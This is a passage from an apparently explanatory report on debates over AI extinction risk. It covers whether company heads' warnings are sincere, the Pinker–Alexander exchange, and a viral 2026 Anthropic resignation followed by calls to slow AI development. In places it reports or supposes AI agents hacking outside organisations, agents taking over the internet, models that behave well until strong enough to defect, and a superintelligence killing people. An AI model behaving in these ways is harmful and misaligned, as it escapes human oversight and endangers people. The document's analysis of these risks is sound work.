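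### What they add to one leader's number

A survey can show whether a leader's opinion is unusual among AI researchers, which interviews with leaders alone cannot. Hinton's public estimate of 10–20% falls between the median and the upper quartile of the latest AI Impacts survey, while LeCun's figure of under 0.01% and Yampolskiy's 99.9% are both far outside the middle half of responses. Repeating a survey with the same wording also lets us see how opinions change over time. This is hard to do with leaders' statements because they describe different outcomes at different times.

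Surveying more people doesn't remove errors they share. With nearly 1,500 respondents, chance differences in who replied move the AI Impacts mean by only about one percentage point. Averaging also cancels out most independent mistakes, but these researchers have read the same arguments, seen the same estimates and worked with the same systems, so they may make the same mistakes. If that shared background shifts their estimates by 15 percentage points in one direction, the average of a million such researchers will also be off by 15 points.

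## Are warnings from the people who build AI sincere or self-serving?

Most of the company heads who warn about extinction probably mean it. Some of them gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and many scientists with no stake in those companies agree. But a sincere warning can still help a business, and Altman talked less about extinction as OpenAI grew. Sincerity also doesn't make the warnings correct, and several well-known sceptics think they are wrong.

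### Four charges

People who distrust the warnings make four main charges: that they are advertising, a bid for favourable regulation, a distraction from present harms, and the product of an ideology. Evidence against one charge can support another, so we need to test them separately.

The historian Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that reinforces a technology company's claims to great power by repeating them. He was mainly criticising academics and journalists, but a company can do the same thing by criticising its own product. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies seeking enormous investment need to look as if they are selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could kill everyone. Customers may conclude that it can also handle everyday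 tasks. If the warnings are advertising, the strongest ones should come from the people selling AI.

Some critics accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, or trying to get rules that suit them. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, compared the campaign for AI regulation to the campaign for Prohibition. He likened sincere safety campaigners to Baptists, who wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was evil, and company heads who would gain from licensing to bootleggers, who wanted the ban so they could sell alcohol at a profit. If Ng and Andreessen are right, we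 would expect the companies to lobby for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made the distraction charge in a reply to the pause letter. They had written a well-known paper comparing language models to "stochastic parrots", which string together likely words without understanding them, and Gebru had lost her job at Google in a dispute over it. In their reply, they supported some of the letter's proposals but objected that its talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from exploited workers, stolen data and the growing power of a few companies. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, made a similar objection to Hinton's warnings that May. Critics in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* also pointed to the energy and other resources that AI consumes. The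 British magazine Prospect quotes the science policy researcher Jack Stilgoe, who fears that if governments write rules for a "future fantasy", they will neglect the technology we already have. If these critics are right, we should expect attention to extinction to reduce attention to present harms.

The ideology charge comes from Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. They argue that the people racing to build superintelligence and the people who fear it share a vision of the future in which machines bring either utopia or the end of humanity. The warnings could be sincere even if this charge is right. But we would then expect the company heads to have believed in the danger for years and to have picked up that belief from the same few books and forums, and we would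 expect people outside those circles to be much less worried.

### What they said before they had companies

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander calls the charges of advertising, distraction and capture all clearly false. Much of his evidence is about dates.

Dario Amodei is his best example. In October 2013, Amodei discussed the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, in a conversation that fills 62 pages of notes. He didn't work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. By 2017 he worked at OpenAI, and he said on a podcast that he hoped organisations building AI could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley later told the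 *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept responding, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

Amodei was arguing about the danger with a few enthusiasts seven years before he had anything to sell, so it is very unlikely that he invented the fear for Anthropic's benefit. Some of his later statements may still have been calculated.

The evidence about Altman is weaker. His 2015 blog post about the threat from superhuman machines came nearly a year before he co-founded OpenAI. But OpenAI's original purpose was to make AI safe, so fear of unsafe AI gave people a reason to fund it. A reader of journalist Garrison Lovely's The Obsolete Newsletter commented that Altman appeared to have talked up extinction to get support, then played it down when safety became less profitable. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible, though he guessed that Altman had believed what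 he wrote in 2015.

Even people who met Musk in private could not always tell what he believed. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, invited him to dinner to persuade him to stop warning about superintelligence. At the dinner, LeCun and two colleagues argued that DeepMind's game-playing systems were useless outside their games and as easy to switch off as a car. Musk replied that AI was improving so fast that it might become dangerous before anyone noticed. According to the journalist Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely quotes, the others were not quite sure whether he meant it or was posturing.

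Alexander's evidence that Amodei was reading and debating these ideas long before he had a company weakens the charge that his warnings are advertising, but it also supports Torres's charge of ideology, since Torres and Gebru would expect such long-held beliefs. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, welcomes a *New York Times* profile that traces Amodei's interest in the subject to 2007, when Amodei had just read *The Singularity Is Near*, by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and told a friend that machines might surpass the human brain within their lifetimes. Torres was at first horrified by Kurzweil's ideas, then was drawn to them and worked for him as a research assistant, and later rejected them.

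### Scientists outside the companies

Alexander also argues that AI experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites the latest AI Impacts survey, in which just over half of the mostly academic respondents put the risk at 10% or more and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority. This shows that worry is common among people with no AI company to promote, but not that they are as worried as company staff. Alexander gives no separate figure for staff, and the survey probably reached too few of them for a comparison.

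Alexander is also a little too quick to call Hinton independent. Hinton worked at Google for a decade and had just left when he began his public warnings. But he probably wasn't trying to promote Google, since he resigned and told reporters that he regretted his life's work. Bengio is a better example of independence because he stayed in academic research. LeCun, who isn't worried, is the only one of the three prizewinners who now runs an AI company, which Alexander values at $3 billion.

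Former employees have sometimes been willing to give up a lot of money. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. But the journalist Alex Kantrowitz points out in his newsletter, Big Technology, that critics of AI companies can also get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. Even so, giving up $2 million for a small chance of a book deal makes little financial sense, unless the person believes what he says.

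The Center for AI Safety listed philosophers, lawyers, economists, physicists and pandemic scientists among the signatories of the extinction statement. Most of these people would gain nothing from OpenAI's success. The variety of their fields is also some evidence against the ideology charge, though some philosophers may have signed because they had read Bostrom, and few economists or physicists could have judged the technical arguments for themselves.

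The forecasting tournament described earlier gives the ideology charge more support. Its experts were more worried than its superforecasters and much more likely to have attended effective altruist meetings, though they may have gone because they were already worried. Torres and Gebru have a harder time explaining Hinton and Bengio, because both spent most of their careers outside these circles and changed their minds late, after seeing what new systems could do.

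### The heads of the biggest companies

In December 2024, Lovely found that Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms at the time. If fear of extinction helped sell AI, we would expect the largest technology companies to be spreading it.

Most of the quotations in Obsolete's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk* are reassuring. In 2016, Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and noted that people had built planes before they worked out how to make them safe. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea was overhyped. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, agreed in February 2023 that runaway AI would be a real problem if it happened, but four months later he said he was "not at all worried" about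 artificial general intelligence arriving. Sundar Pichai was an exception. He told CBS that the downside was humanity losing control of the technology, though the presenter then recast this in a voiceover as a remark about fake images.

Jensen Huang's statements are probably the best test of whether technology leaders warn about AI to increase sales. He ran Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, so he profited from almost anyone's enthusiasm for AI. The company's market value had risen about eightfold in two years. When a *New Yorker* reporter said that a robot had given him chills, Huang replied that it was no different from how microwaves work. If he had thought fear was good for sales, he would have had a strong reason to encourage it.

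Lovely was arguing a case and chose these quotations himself. They are strong evidence against a conspiracy by the whole industry, but weaker evidence against a strategy by two or three newcomers. Microsoft and Amazon already had millions of customers and didn't need to frighten people to get their attention, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were small companies that needed to look important. Lovely himself thinks OpenAI has benefited most from hype.

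The newcomers' later statements don't fit a simple advertising strategy either. In November 2023, Altman said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct and that we were heading for "the best world ever". A year later, he predicted that artificial general intelligence would "matter much less" than people thought. Amodei published a long essay in October 2024 on how good life with AI could be. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) the next month, he said he had never liked the term and that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down", but by September 2026 he was asking the industry to slow down.

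Lovely thinks the two men softened their tone in 2024 because of investors, lawyers and the threat of regulation, though he acknowledges that they may have changed their minds. If he is right about the pressure, self-interest led them to hide some of their fear when it was inconvenient, rather than to exaggerate the danger.

### What the companies lobbied for

A company seeking regulatory capture would ask for strict rules and keep asking until it got them. Altman asked for a licensing agency in May 2023, which is why the accusation that he sought regulatory capture persisted. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quotes the journalist Natasha Lomas, who noted that the extinction statement called for policymakers to reduce the risk but not for a pause, which would have affected OpenAI's lead. Meanwhile, OpenAI was seeking ways to influence how democracies would govern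 AI.

But Altman wanted the strict rules for future models and resisted rules for the ones he was already selling. That month he told developers that regulating existing models would be a big mistake, according to a company blog post that was later taken down at OpenAI's request. He also threatened to pull out of Europe if its AI Act became too burdensome, but quickly backed down. An investigation that November found that Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had been influential in an unsuccessful attempt to exempt models like the one behind ChatGPT from the Act.

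Google, Meta and OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 is harder to interpret. Lovely treats it as proof that most of the industry doesn't want regulation, but the law fell mainly on the largest developers, so a company that wanted rules to hurt small rivals would also have opposed it. Altman's reversal on licensing in 2025 is clearer evidence, because by then he had access to the president and could have pressed for licences.

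Political donations also suggest that OpenAI's warnings are not an attempt to capture regulators by frightening them. Brockman, the company's president, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a fund that backs candidates who oppose strict AI regulation. He backed out of a second gift of the same size in 2026, according to a *New York Times* report that Shapira lists in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. If OpenAI were using fear to win regulation that favored it, its president would probably not fund opponents of strict regulation.

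A more accurate charge might be that some companies used talk of distant dangers to delay present regulation. This would explain both Altman's request for licences and his resistance to the European law. It resembles the distraction charge, which has not held up well as a claim about attention in general. In the Swedish opinion pieces described earlier, warnings about short-term harms increased more than warnings about long-term ones, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in an experiment that reading about extinction didn't make people less worried about present harms. Altman also talked to senators about jobs at the 2023 hearing, when he could easily have turned their attention to extinction.

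By 2026, critics had a newer version of the self-interest charge. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes, without endorsing, the theory that company heads want to slow down AI because they are spending ruinous amounts on a race that nobody can win. An agreed slowdown could save AI companies money, just as two shops in a price war would both make more if they agreed to stop. This theory would explain calls for everyone to slow down together, but so would sincere fear, because a frightened company head would also see little point in stopping alone. A company's choice would reveal more if it had to give up profit to get a slowdown.

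### Would frightening people be good marketing?

Alexander's third argument is that if the corporate plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb". Kantrowitz similarly writes that if the warnings of 2026 were marketing, they were "a massive failure." He notes that AI is already unpopular in America, and that politicians responded to the warnings by calling for hearings and for pauses in building data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic needed those data centres to keep growing, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

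This is a good argument against a deliberate campaign, but a warning can frighten a town council and still impress an investor. Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic's public share offering was due that day, so the warnings had not done enough damage to stop it. We can't tell whether investors would have paid more or less for the shares if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Serazio's research gives another reason to doubt that warning of danger helps sell AI. He studied more than seventy television advertisements for AI and found themes such as efficiency and helping entrepreneurs. In the advertisements he describes, AI organises book clubs and writes fan letters for children. Companies apparently want AI to seem useful and rather ordinary when they pay to choose the message.

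Serazio replies that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", and that it is part of the sales pitch whether or not the speaker intends it. He is right that a sincere speaker can profit from a warning, just as an honest doctor makes money when patients take a disease seriously. But if intention doesn't matter, his argument is a claim about how warnings affect sales, not a charge against the speaker. Testing that claim would require comparing companies' sales or share prices before and after their heads spoke, and separating the effect of the warnings from that of new products.

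### If they believe it, why do they keep building?

The companies' conduct seems to be the strongest evidence that they don't believe their warnings. Most people who thought their work had a 20% chance of killing everyone would stop doing it. Kantrowitz notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to build AI that can improve itself, which could bring the machines they say they fear much sooner.

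But a founder can believe AI is dangerous and still keep building it. Suppose he thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% if he leaves the race to less careful companies, and 15% if he takes part and makes AI safer. By his estimates, he reduces the risk by continuing, even though he is helping to build something that could cause a catastrophe. Musk, Altman and Amodei have each used some version of this reasoning to justify starting a new company.

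The founder loses sleep and perhaps some customers over his belief in the danger, but his belief that the world is safer if *he* builds the machine makes him rich, so he has much less reason to check it carefully. If self-interest has distorted the company heads' thinking, we should expect to find the distortion in this second belief. The two numbers in the example are private guesses. If the true risk were 20% with him and 18% without him, he would be making things worse while sincerely trying to help.

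We can also misjudge what people believe from their conduct, because people care about different things. Several people have said that Google's co-founder Larry Page thought AI might replace us and saw this as the next step in evolution. He reportedly called attempts to prevent it "speciesist". Someone with those values could fully believe the extinction statement and still keep building AI.

An employee at one of the leading companies told Lovely that people's concern was usually genuine, based on private conversations with nearly everyone relevant. This is the word of one anonymous person with a stake in the answer, but it agrees with the older records. The *Prospect* article, which argues that the warnings are badly mistaken, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that technology companies spent years encouraging the myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody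 else could understand, and now seem to believe it themselves.

### Sceptics who argue about the claim

Some sceptics leave motives aside and dispute the danger. Gary Marcus signed the pause letter, so he is unlikely to think that everyone who warns about AI is self-serving. But in an essay that spring, he distinguished the risk from AI in general from the risk from superintelligence, and said he was more worried about unreliable systems in wide use. LeCun questions both the motives and the danger. Lovely calls him one of the loudest promoters of the theory that AI companies are frightening people to capture regulators, but LeCun's main argument, that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, doesn't depend on the companies' motives.

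The most public argument of this kind was between Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, and Alexander in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker to a live debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thought debates before an audience rewarded put-downs rather than the truth. He praised Alexander's integrity as "inspiring" but stood by his view that most doom scenarios, starting with the paperclip machine, were preposterous. Alexander was less polite in return, accusing Pinker of having spread personal attacks on worried people, including the claim that they feared AI only because they were male.

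Pinker mainly criticizes how worried people reason. In a message published as Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused them of "a bad epistemic habit" of starting with a couple of assumptions and then adding one dubious step after another. His letter to Alexander also rejected the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that runs from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. He also thinks such a system can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting, so it couldn't work out how to take over the world just by thinking hard.

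In his reply, Alexander wrote that he needed only the obvious fact that GPT-6 was more intelligent than GPT-3. He reminded Pinker of his doubts in 2023 that language models would improve exponentially. A year earlier, Marcus had pointed out that the models of the time couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. GPT-4 later managed this easily. Alexander also cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on a benchmark, so a model that is better at one kind of task is usually better at others. He answered the objection that intelligence has many dimensions by saying that size does too, but a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

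Alexander wins the argument about whether AI will keep getting more capable, as far as the record up to 2026 can settle it. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, Pinker admitted that he had underestimated language models and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly. But Alexander's evidence is about test scores, and it doesn't show that a machine far better than us at tests would want power, or that it could get power without the slow experiments Pinker thinks it would need.

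Pinker replied at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). He opened with a scenario Alexander had co-written, in which a superintelligence seems safe, cures most diseases, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He also noted that Alexander had put the chance of extinction by AI at one in five one time and one in three another. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes Pinker's description of such estimates as "moods with decimal points."

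Robbins, writing in the persona of the novelist Ayn Rand, observes that Pinker and Alexander agree on more than their tone suggests. Both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, but not ban it. Pinker's list of dangers includes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper restraints, and he wants independent oversight and careful safety engineering. They reached this agreement by arguing about machines, whereas Alexander's complaint about personal attacks produced only a denial.

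### How much does the speaker's motive matter?

The motive behind a warning matters a lot when people can't check the claim themselves. A roofer profits from finding a leak, but his motive doesn't matter if the homeowner can see a puddle in the attic. Similarly, people can examine a company head's explanation of why a machine might resist correction, but if he only puts the risk at "25%", they have to take his word for it.

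Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. You then hear a warning from an expert who would give it 80% of the time if AI were dangerous and 20% of the time if it weren't. You should now put the chance at about 17%, since 0.05 × 0.8 is 0.04, 0.95 × 0.2 is 0.19, and 0.04 is about 17% of the total, 0.23. If the warning came from a salesman who would give it 80% of the time in either case, you should stay at 5%. You shouldn't go below 5%, because a selfish motive isn't evidence that AI is safe.

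The same calculation shows why the ideology charge, if true, would weaken the warnings nearly as much as the charge of lying. A sincere believer who would see doom in any evidence will, like a liar, give the warning whether or not AI is dangerous. A speaker's honesty therefore matters less than whether he would have said something else if the facts had been different. Hinton does well on this test because he publicly changed his mind after seeing new systems. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose $2 million shows he was sincere, but we would need to know his reasons to tell whether he was right.

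The same reasoning applies to reassurances. Huang stood to gain or lose a fortune on AI and would probably have compared it to a microwave whether or not it was dangerous, so his confidence shouldn't make us less worried.

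## Why did one resignation in September 2026 reach a mass audience?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI could kill everyone. Two days later, his post had over 150 million views. It probably spread so far because he described the danger in plain words and a senior colleague still at Anthropic agreed with him within a day, adding a number. Most earlier warnings had only one of these advantages. Luck and people's existing dislike of AI probably helped too.

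### What Coxon wrote

Coxon, a British mathematician then aged 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. According to RMF24's Polish news report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, he moved to Anthropic because it had a reputation for taking safety more seriously.

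Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints his posts. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He was reporting other people's beliefs about the danger and gave no probability. A few lines later, he qualified the claim about developers by saying that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the danger but carried on because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

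He urged researchers at AI companies to call for different conditions. He thought agreements between American companies were now more feasible, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

His complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but never fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he feared that it would have to cut corners. He was harsher in his post, where he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly".

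Coxon also told Axios that he had left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. (TechSpot reported that he joined in July, which would mean he stayed only two months.) He therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

### Hubinger's number, and who supported it

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. In a second post he said the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, so his estimate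 mostly concerns systems that did not yet exist.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years" and that more senior employees were generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Joe Benton, also a researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

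On 9 September, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% seemed a reasonable estimate. According to NDTV Profit, he added that AI could do terrible damage without acting in the physical world, because it could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people". The presenter answers him with "Wow… oh my God" in a clip the programme posted.

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board the same day. He wrote that if we built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected us to lose control of it permanently, and "most people could die." Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) treats this as support for the extinction warning, although the death of most people would fall short of extinction. Semafor also presents him as someone who had long believed that AI would develop gradually and that people would make it safe, but he had already estimated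 in 2023 that the chance of an irreversibly ruined future was about 50%.

Computertrends' Czech article *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* notes that Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that many researchers put the risk much lower or at zero. These researchers don't expect AI's abilities to jump ahead in the way he fears. Coxon's remark about OpenAI also suggests that opinion inside the companies was more divided than his sentence about AI's developers implies.

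### How the number changed as people repeated it

Many reports mixed Coxon's claim with Hubinger's. Coxon gave a deadline of the end of the decade but no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability and a later deadline of September 2036, ten years after his post.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) attributed Hubinger's 10% figure to Coxon, citing *Business Insider*. Novara Media's headline, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, combines Coxon's words and Hubinger's deadline in a single quotation. Axios said at the start of its report that all three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade", although Hubinger had given a longer period of up to a decade.

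"By 2030" is a fair version of Coxon's deadline, and *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, on the Croatian site Dalmacija Danas, used it that way in its headline. Amanda Shendruk and *The Irish Times* both wrongly attached it to Hubinger's figure, which was 10% over ten years. If the risk were the same every year, that would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030. The mistake could also lead somebody to say in January 2031 that Hubinger had been wrong because we were still alive, when his forecast still had more than five years to run.

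*Shut It Down*, from the South African site Briefly, wrongly described Hubinger as a former employee. This omits the most unusual thing about his statement, which is that he made it while working for the company.

Fortune (2026) overstated the audience when it reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people. X counts views, and the same person can view a post several times, so we don't know how many people read them.

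### Earlier warnings that spread less

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million in its first 48 hours. The table also includes three warnings that have no comparable view count because they weren't single posts.

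| Warning | Date | Who gave it | What they said | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike's resignation | May 2024 | A departing head of alignment at OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone | – |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | The Future of Life Institute and its signatories | Nobody should build superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | – |
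| Sharma's resignation | February 2026 | A departing safety researcher at Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | July 2026 | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies | The US government should help develop ways to slow AI down | – |
| Coxon's resignation | September 2026 | A departing researcher, then serving colleagues | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Over 150 million |

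Yudkowsky and Soares's book became a bestseller, and its title is at least as blunt as anything Coxon wrote. But Yudkowsky had been giving such warnings for over twenty years, and neither author worked for an AI company. The Statement on Superintelligence had an unusual mix of signatories, from Hinton and Bengio to Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, but few of them were building the technology.

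"Pacing the Frontier" had the opposite problem. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories, so the speakers were very close to the technology. But they made a cautious request, asking Washington to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. That phrase would not make ordinary readers think they might die.

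The letter may still have mattered more than its modest publicity suggests, because persuading a few executives can have more effect than a post that millions of people scroll past. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described support for a slowdown as having reached "a historic tipping point" that July, and Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down.

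### Which explanations can we test?

**Who was speaking.** Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, found Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation (Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* says the reply made the warning "vastly more explosive." X could check the reply's effect using its hourly view counts. If views of Coxon's thread were levelling off before Hubinger replied and then rose sharply, the reply probably explains the mass audience. But Computertrends reports that the thread had tens of millions of views within hours, so it may have been spreading fast without the reply.

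The wording of Hubinger's statement helped the resignation reach a mass audience. Axios compares the statement to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. People inside an AI company can use 10% to mean that nobody really knows, but people outside hear a risk they would never accept from an airline.

One experiment could test both the wording and the speaker. Researchers would randomly show people either Coxon's sentence or the July letter's, attribute it to either a current employee or an outside campaigner, and ask whether they would share it. Comparing the four groups could show whether plain words matter more when an insider says them, as the table suggests. The six warnings alone can't establish this because they differ in many ways.

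AI agents from several companies had hacked outside organisations during the summer, which made losing control of AI easier to imagine. But "Pacing the Frontier" came out after the best-known case and still reached far fewer people than the resignation did.

Lichtenberg gives most weight to existing dislike of AI, specifically the American backlash against data centres. Public opinion turned against them in polls in February and March 2026, and over the summer the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict their construction. There was no such anger when Hinton left Google in 2023.

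The dates fit this explanation only partly. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, which may be why his post did worse, but the employees' letter didn't get a similar response in July, when the backlash was well under way. Location would be a better test, because if anger about data centres explains the reaction, Coxon's post should have spread most in areas with a local fight over one. News sites in Poland, Croatia, India and South Africa also ran the story, so American electricity bills can't explain all the interest, though foreign outlets often pick up whatever is big in America.

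**The coming share sale.** Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that Axios said could reach $2 trillion. That gave financial reporters a reason to cover the story and cynics a reason to share it as a marketing stunt. The sale was over by 20 November (Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*), so we could test this explanation by checking whether similar warnings got less attention afterwards. The test would be weak, because such warnings were no longer new by then.

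**Publicity and timing.** Coxon gave the *Wall Street Journal* an interview to accompany his post on X. RMF24 notes that on the same day OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Two days earlier, Pachocki had called for a coordinated slowdown. Reporters were therefore already writing about how fast AI was improving.

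Another possible explanation is luck. Lichtenberg also describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it themselves. Something as trivial as which large account shares a post first can start a cascade. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so 150 million views are no evidence that Coxon was right. Luck is the hardest explanation to test because we can't rerun September 2026 to see whether the same post would spread as widely again. It is also a reason to be suspicious of the other explanations, since almost any feature of a viral post can look like the cause afterwards.

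The July letter is the most useful comparison because it came only six weeks earlier. The incidents, the backlash and the insiders were already there, but the letter didn't plainly say that everyone might die, so I would first test wording as the explanation.

### Amodei asks for a slower pace

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that the industry must slow the rate at which it makes AI more capable (Amodei, 2026). He had supported the idea for at least six weeks, since he had signed the July letter, from which he took the phrase "pacing the frontier". The timing still made the essay look like a reply to Coxon, who may have affected when Amodei published or how many people paid attention.

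Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was that the recent incidents alarmed him. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly might take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which would be a catastrophe but far short of extinction.

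He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to make such agreements.
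3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the problem of checking that everyone complies.

He asked for less than the 2023 pause letter had, since companies could keep training models under his proposal. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 had made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thought that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

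This is a reasonable point about research, but governments also needed time to write laws and negotiate agreements, and they could have begun in 2023 however weak the models were. If Amodei is right about the speed of progress, they now have much less time.

### The other company heads reply

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis was also supportive.

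These replies committed them to very little beyond the first step. Musk backed the argument without naming any policy (Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). He later said that research was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding them would help against criminals who misuse AI, but it would do much less about the danger Amodei had described first, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

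On 15 September, Zuckerberg rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He argued that companies already have good reasons to make AI safe, because customers don't want agents that ignore their instructions and the law makes companies pay for harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. He also wanted companies to spend most of their computing power on products instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement".

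His argument works for faults that customers notice, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, because they will complain or switch to another company. The argument fails for a model that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. A company that delays alone also risks falling behind, which was why Amodei wanted an agreement.

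Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, raised a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he didn't think the industry should be allowed to police itself, least of all under the company that was winning. A slowdown that everybody joins tends to preserve the existing order, and Amodei wrote that companies could slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a good reason for somebody else to set the pace, but it doesn't show that the pace is safe.

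### What politicians did with it

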